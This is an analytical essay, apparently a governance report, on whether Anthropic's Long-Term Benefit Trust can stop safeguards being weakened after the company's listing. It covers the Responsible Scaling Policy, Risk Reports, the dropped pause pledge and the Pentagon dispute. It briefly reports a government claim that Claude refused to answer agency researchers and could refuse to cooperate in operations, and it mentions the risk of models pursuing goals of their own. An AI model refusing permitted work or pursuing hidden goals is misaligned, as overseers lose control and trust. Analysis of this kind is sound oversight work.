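Suppose Anthropic told investors that it tested every model for six weeks, then secretly cut testing to two weeks, and its shares fell when the news came out. People who had bought shares could sue to recover some of their losses, but the court would not order Anthropic to restore the six weeks of testing. Anthropic could have avoided the suit by announcing the cut, or by never promising a specific length of testing. The threat of such suits makes it harder to drop a safeguard in secret, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep safety promises vague. Anthropic has already protected itself with more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in its registration statement (Jarvis 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential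 Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*).

Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley sees more good than harm in this. He told Ortutay that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. The November amendment gives his view some support, because Anthropic disclosed in it that it was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy that would require human review of some research decisions. That disclosure lets outsiders object before the changes happen.

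### Whether Anthropic is less exposed than OpenAI was

Anthropic is in a much stronger position against its investors than OpenAI was. Mowshowitz notes that in October it still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its strategic partners mostly hold stock without votes, and the founders cast 50.1 per cent of the general vote. No investor can therefore threaten to leave it unable to pay its staff next month, or realistically hope to win a campaign for new directors.

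| Source of pressure | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need for money | Strong | Largely gone for now, may return before 2030 |
| Investors' votes | None | Founders outvote them on general matters |
| One dominant supplier | Microsoft | Several large suppliers |
| Staff leaving together | Decisive | Remains, at a higher price for whoever hires them |
| Share price | No public price | Acts through staff pay and the cost of new capital |
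| Customers leaving | Some looked for a second supplier | Remains |

The founders' votes protect the company from its investors but leave the trust exposed to pressure from the founders. Altman needed Microsoft to give his staff somewhere to go. Anthropic's founders already have the loyalty of many employees and half of the general vote. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, staff who were ready to resign could vote to overrule it instead. Fried welcomed the override that existed before the listing because he expected trustees to back off when investors strongly objected. Since the listing, the trustees have more reason to worry about objections from the founders than from investors.

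Unlike Altman, however, founders who threatened to resign would be risking their places in Founder LLC, which they lose if they quit. If five of the seven left, the Class F share would also begin to lapse. The trust would still elect most of the remaining company's board. The founders would therefore do better to stay and argue, so trustees with a successor in mind and a public explanation ready would have more time than OpenAI's directors had.

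## How far control of board seats protects the safeguards

Even trustees who withstand this pressure make no decisions about safeguards. They choose directors, the directors oversee the officers, and the officers and their staff train the models and write the terms of use. None of the powers Anthropic disclosed for its listing lets the trust veto a release, a contract or the removal of a safeguard, or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic planned it this way. In 2023 it expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI", with most directors accountable to the trust as well as to stockholders.

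### From the trustees to the model

The trust knows most about the first of these steps and least about the last, where people actually change safeguards.

| Who decides what | What the trust learns | How soon | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees choose directors | Anything it asks candidates, and the company's view of them | Before it acts | Elect and remove three directors freely, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
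| Directors adopt policy and oversee officers | Proposed changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and other business if it asks or a director tells it | Before the vote on the RSP, at no fixed time otherwise | Give advice, or replace directors before they vote |
| Officers and staff train models and set terms of use | Regular briefings and Risk Reports | Often after the decision | Ask questions, request an outside review, or urge directors to step in |

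A director elected by the trust will usually hear about a dispute before the board votes, and could warn the trustees. In 2013 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director understood to represent it. Nobody has tested whether the Class T directors represent the trust in that sense. A cautious director might therefore ask the company's lawyers before passing on a confidential board paper, which could delay the warning by several days.

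The trust learns about the officers' decisions mainly from Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the policy and interprets it. The two send the report, with their decision, to the board and the trust only after they have approved it.

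News of a weakened safeguard could take about seven months to reach the trustees through the Risk Reports. Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy changes in its protections, but generally in the next Risk Report. Reports can be six months apart, and each can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the longest delay would follow a change made just after a report's cut-off date. The briefings should usually be quicker, because they cover plans for training and protecting models as well as finished work, but Anthropic doesn't specify how often it will hold them.

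Employees would often be the first to know if management broke the policy, but the policy gives them no way to report it to the trustees. They can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, to an executive who does not report to that officer, or, if the complaint is about the officer, to a director. The board gets an update on complaints every quarter and must be told promptly of any proven breach that creates a serious safety risk. Anthropic makes no such promise to the trust, although under earlier commitments the officer reported to both the board and the trust every quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy.

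Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If those evaluators could speak to the trustees directly, the trustees would no longer depend for information on the people they are supposed to check.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust

Anthropic has given the trust more to do in the RSP over time, and most of the additions date from 2026.

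| Version | In force from | The trust's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The board consults it before changing the policy |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Also receives Risk Reports once officers have approved them, advises on outside reviewers, can judge a published report too heavily redacted, and must approve certain reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Can also request an outside review, must approve the reviewers, and gets regular briefings |
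| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No change |

Anthropic's change log for the policy shows that version 3.2 added the right to request a review, nine weeks after the major rewrite in February.

The approval right is the closest thing the trust has to a veto. It applies when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create. Suppose a new model could help a skilled team make a dangerous virus. If the officers argue that their protections contain the danger, they can approve the Risk Report themselves, but if they argue that the danger is high and a rival's model already offers the same help, the board and the trust must both approve it.

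*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk. The policy sets a higher bar, since the marginal-risk argument must play a major role in the decision. Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether it does. The officers approve the report first, so they are well placed to describe a comparison with rivals as a minor point.

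The approval right has two other gaps. First, it covers Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not publish with every release. When the company releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis, which the approval rule does not clearly cover. Second, the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so if the trustees refused to approve a report, the directors could remove the trustees' right to refuse. The trust's only defence would be its power to replace the directors.

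An outside review will seldom arrive in time to stop a release. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for their public comments within 30 days, so the process can take 37 days. If management cut a model's testing from six weeks to two, it would save only 28 days, so the model could be on sale before the reviewers finished. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the board and the trust look at a report, but has not promised to.

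The review is still worth having because the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, must have access to nearly everything, and can publish their criticism of the company. Trustees without a technical background could ask for a review whenever they doubted what management told them. They could also choose a private review, which would inform only them.

Fewer employees can now check the full reports. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to show the text to at least 200 people, about 4 per cent of the 5,300 who worked there in September. Anthropic said some material had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew, which is plausible. But the trustees now depend more on a small group to notice a misleading passage.

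### The board's safety and risk committee

The board has a committee for safety and risk. According to KSL, its members when Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose Narasimhan and probably Liddell, so its appointees may fill the whole committee.

A committee like this can give a subject more time than a full board meeting allows. Two directors could spend a day with the people who test a model, and then tell the others whether the last four weeks of testing usually find anything. Narasimhan's experience in the drug industry suits him to that question, though neither member has a background in AI safety.

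Published accounts of the filing name the committee's members but don't describe their powers. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its authority to a committee, so Anthropic could let this one delay a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that its equivalent committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. If Anthropic's committee can only advise, its members need two more votes on a full board to stop anything. The trust also has no direct say over who sits on the committee, though it can remove a Class T director from the board.

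### Dropping the pledge to pause

The first real test came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised never to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless protections kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this "a public commitment". If the protections were not ready, the company would have to wait, whatever its rivals did.

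Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise with a narrower one. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could squeeze two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
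- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

As long as OpenAI and Google release models of similar strength, the first situation will seldom arise. The second requires every competitor to be careful, so one careless company would free Anthropic from the commitment. Anthropic can still pause at other times, as it made clear in version 3.1.

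In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests could not show definitively whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds had not persuaded others to act. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest protections might be impossible for one company alone. Researchers at RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers without help from the national security community. Anthropic added that it could technically have kept its promise by defining the future protections loosely, but thought this would have been dishonest, given the policy's purpose.

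There is a good argument for the change, since careless companies would lead development if only careful ones paused. But a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and this promise was getting close to that point. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic acknowledged that it was rewriting the policy before reaching the higher levels.

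#### What the board and the trust did

Under the rules in force at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose the change, and the board had to approve it in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed these rules, the directors voted for the new policy after the trustees had a chance to comment. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither the board nor the trust, and the trustees have not published any advice they gave.

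Semafor reports that an unnamed board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did to keep himself from steering towards the Sirens. If the attribution is right, at least one director preferred flexibility to binding commitments. An executive told TIME that promises made alone were of little use when competitors were "blazing ahead".

The trust was in a weak position in February. It had only three trustees, one of whom had joined the month before, and by Anthropic's later count it had appointed three of the six directors. A trust-appointed majority took office seven weeks after the vote. If the trust had filled its seats as soon as it could, it would have had enough directors to reject the proposal.

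The trustees may not have wanted to reject the change. All three may have found Anthropic's reasons convincing, and they may also have negotiated for something in return. The same version introduced the right to approve reports based on marginal risk, which is the argument that replaced the old pledge. Either way, the trust did not prevent the most important weakening of a safeguard since its creation, and no outsider can tell whether it tried.

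### The Pentagon's demand

In the same week, Anthropic refused to weaken a different set of safeguards. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two of those uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

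Amodei appears to have made the decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had "held firm" with his employees' support, and that the stance might help the company recruit idealistic engineers before its listing. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also treated the decision as Amodei's, accusing him of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the American military personally. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes an open letter in which some OpenAI and Google employees supported him and warned that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly criticised the Pentagon's threats.

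On 3 March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed the government to keep its products out of military contracts. Amodei told reporters that Anthropic would go to court but was still trying to reach a deal, and would serve every branch of government "under our red lines" (Deseret News, 2026).

There is no public sign that the trust took part, or that the board voted. The trustees may well have discussed it, since Fontaine runs a national security think tank. But most of the trust's formal role is in the RSP, which deals with catastrophic risks, while Anthropic's limits on military customers are in its terms of use. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to check major contracts against the RSP, but a contract that allowed mass surveillance could pass that check. The trustees would have had to rely on their general right to ask for information.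 The company can refuse to share confidential customer information, and some of the facts in a military contract would also be classified.

#### The litigation

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had misapplied the law and punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

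The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without hostile intent. The majority thought that the second statute, unlike the first, did not require hostile intent, and that it was enough for the Pentagon to reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge read both statutes as requiring malice.

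Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Reuters. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could promise to keep its products safe if the Pentagon could blacklist companies for any safeguard it disliked. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

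Anthropic's refusal keeps costing it money until it wins. The company puts its losses in the billions of dollars, but no court has confirmed that figure.

#### What the refusal tells us about the trust

The refusal shows that Anthropic's management would accept a large loss to keep a safeguard. It is weaker evidence about the trust, because the trustees had nothing to prevent. They might have helped indirectly. A chief executive about to lose billions in government business may worry that his directors will dismiss him. Amodei may have worried less because trustees with no stake in the share price had chosen half of his directors, though he might have refused anyway.

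A settlement would be the harder test. The Pentagon could offer to withdraw the designation if Anthropic accepted all lawful uses, and the offer would become more tempting with each month of lost contracts. The trustees might not learn of the deal until a Class T director saw the draft.

### Four ways to remove a safeguard

How much the trust can do depends on who wants to remove the safeguard and whether the trustees object. Suppose again that Anthropic tests each new model outside the company for six weeks, and someone wants to cut this to two.

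#### Management acts alone

If the six weeks are only an internal practice, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can shorten them without asking the board. The trustees may learn of the change at a briefing, from a director or in the next Risk Report, probably after the release. They can request an outside review and urge the directors to restore the six weeks for the next model. For the model already on sale, the trust can only reveal the change, and a private review would reveal it to very few people.

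Management has less freedom if the six weeks are written into the RSP, because only the board can amend the RSP. The trust would hear of a proposed change before it took effect. Writing a safeguard into the RSP therefore protects it more than keeping it as a habit, even though the board can amend the RSP at its next meeting.

#### The founders have a willing board

Suppose the founders want to amend the RSP and at least four directors agree, including one the trust chose. The trustees have doubts but do not want to replace any directors. The board must consult them and then vote. Anthropic must publish the new policy by the day it takes effect and list the changes from the old one.

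The trust can delay the change for as long as the consultation lasts, but Anthropic sets no minimum period. The change then goes ahead publicly, and outsiders would not learn that the trustees had doubted it unless a trustee told them. Something similar may have happened in February 2026.

#### The founders want it and the trustees refuse

Trustees willing to fight have more tools. The founders' best argument would probably be that four extra weeks of testing at Anthropic make the world no safer, because rivals test for only two weeks. If this argument about marginal risk played a major role in a Risk Report, the trust could refuse to approve the report.

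The founders could respond by asking the board to amend the RSP. The trust's three directors would probably lose that vote unless the seventh director joined them. With that director's support, they could stop the amendment, order management to keep the six weeks and, as a last resort, dismiss the chief executive.

If the trust won, the founders could still try to overrule it with the employees' votes, or rely on the staff's loyalty to put pressure on the directors. Such a campaign would take weeks, which might be enough for a single model because the safeguard requires only a four-week delay. To keep a permanent limit, such as the ban on fully autonomous weapons, the trust would have to win every later round as well. The trust can therefore stop a removal in this case if it has four votes ready, and can probably delay it if it has three and acts early. A public fight would also reveal more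 about the dispute than any report.

#### Everyone agrees

If the founders, directors and trustees all think two weeks is enough, the trust neither stops nor delays the change. They may be right, but they may also share a mistake that few of them could spot, because they have all heard the same explanation from the same staff.

Whether a problem comes to light then depends on what Anthropic itself publishes. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the report that readers could not judge the risk. Without that review, any objection would have to come from an employee, a researcher who reads the log of changes, or a government.

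### Three years without a public disagreement

There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's management since it was created in 2023. In that time, it left seats empty for long periods, the pledge to pause disappeared, and a trustee moved to a senior job at the company. Critics can reasonably ask whether the trust's power has made any difference.

The Trust's defenders can reply that a power to choose directors should work without open conflict. Managers don't make proposals they know the directors will reject, and directors who have doubts raise them before a vote. A trust that had to replace directors every year would probably have chosen them badly.

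The timing of version 3.2 supports this reply a little. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust's directors made up a majority of the board, and 15 days later version 3.2 gave the trust the right to approve outside reviewers and request reviews. Managers seldom volunteer to let others choose their reviewers, so the trustees or their directors may have asked for the change. The officers may equally have proposed it to answer criticism of version 3.0.

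Company audits show why an overseer's public silence is weak evidence of how strict it is. A strict auditor privately makes managers correct their accounts before signing them, while a lax one signs them at once, so both leave a long record of clean reports. Investors discover the difference only when a company like Enron collapses. Regulators accepted that this was a problem, and since 2019 auditors of large listed companies in America have had to describe in their reports the matters that required the hardest judgements.

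The critics have the stronger case on the present evidence, mainly because the trustees did not tell the public whether they agreed with the February 2026 change to the company's central safety promise. Anthropic created the trust for rare, important decisions of that kind. The reply could still be true, but only the trustees could show it. They could publish a short annual report listing the changes on which the board consulted them, the reviews they requested and any advice the board rejected. They could leave out customers' secrets and delay publication by a few months, and nothing in the published rules appears to forbid such a report.
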